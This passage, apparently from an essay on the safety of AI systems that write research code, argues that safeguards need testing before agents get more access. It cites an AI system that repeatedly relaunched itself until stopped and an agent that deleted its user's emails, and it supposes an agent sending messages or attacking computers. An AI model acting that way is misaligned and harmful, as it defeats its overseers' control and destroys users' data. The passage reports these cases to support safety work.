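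A search that writes research code can do damage even without internet access. The AI Scientist, for example, relaunched itself repeatedly until someone intervened. The larger concern is that the search's output may become part of the next system that writes research code. The claim about capability matters most here, because one improvement can speed up the search for others. But a flawed training method could also affect every model that researchers later train with it.

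When a search acts in the world, a review may come too late, as with the OpenClaw agent that deleted its user's emails. Before giving the system access, a developer should therefore have evidence that the safeguards work.

Giving a search more access can move it from one row of the table to another, even if its algorithm stays the same. For example, a research agent given internet access to download a dataset could also send messages or attack other computers. Developers should repeat their safety tests before granting such access, even if the search has run safely for months without it.
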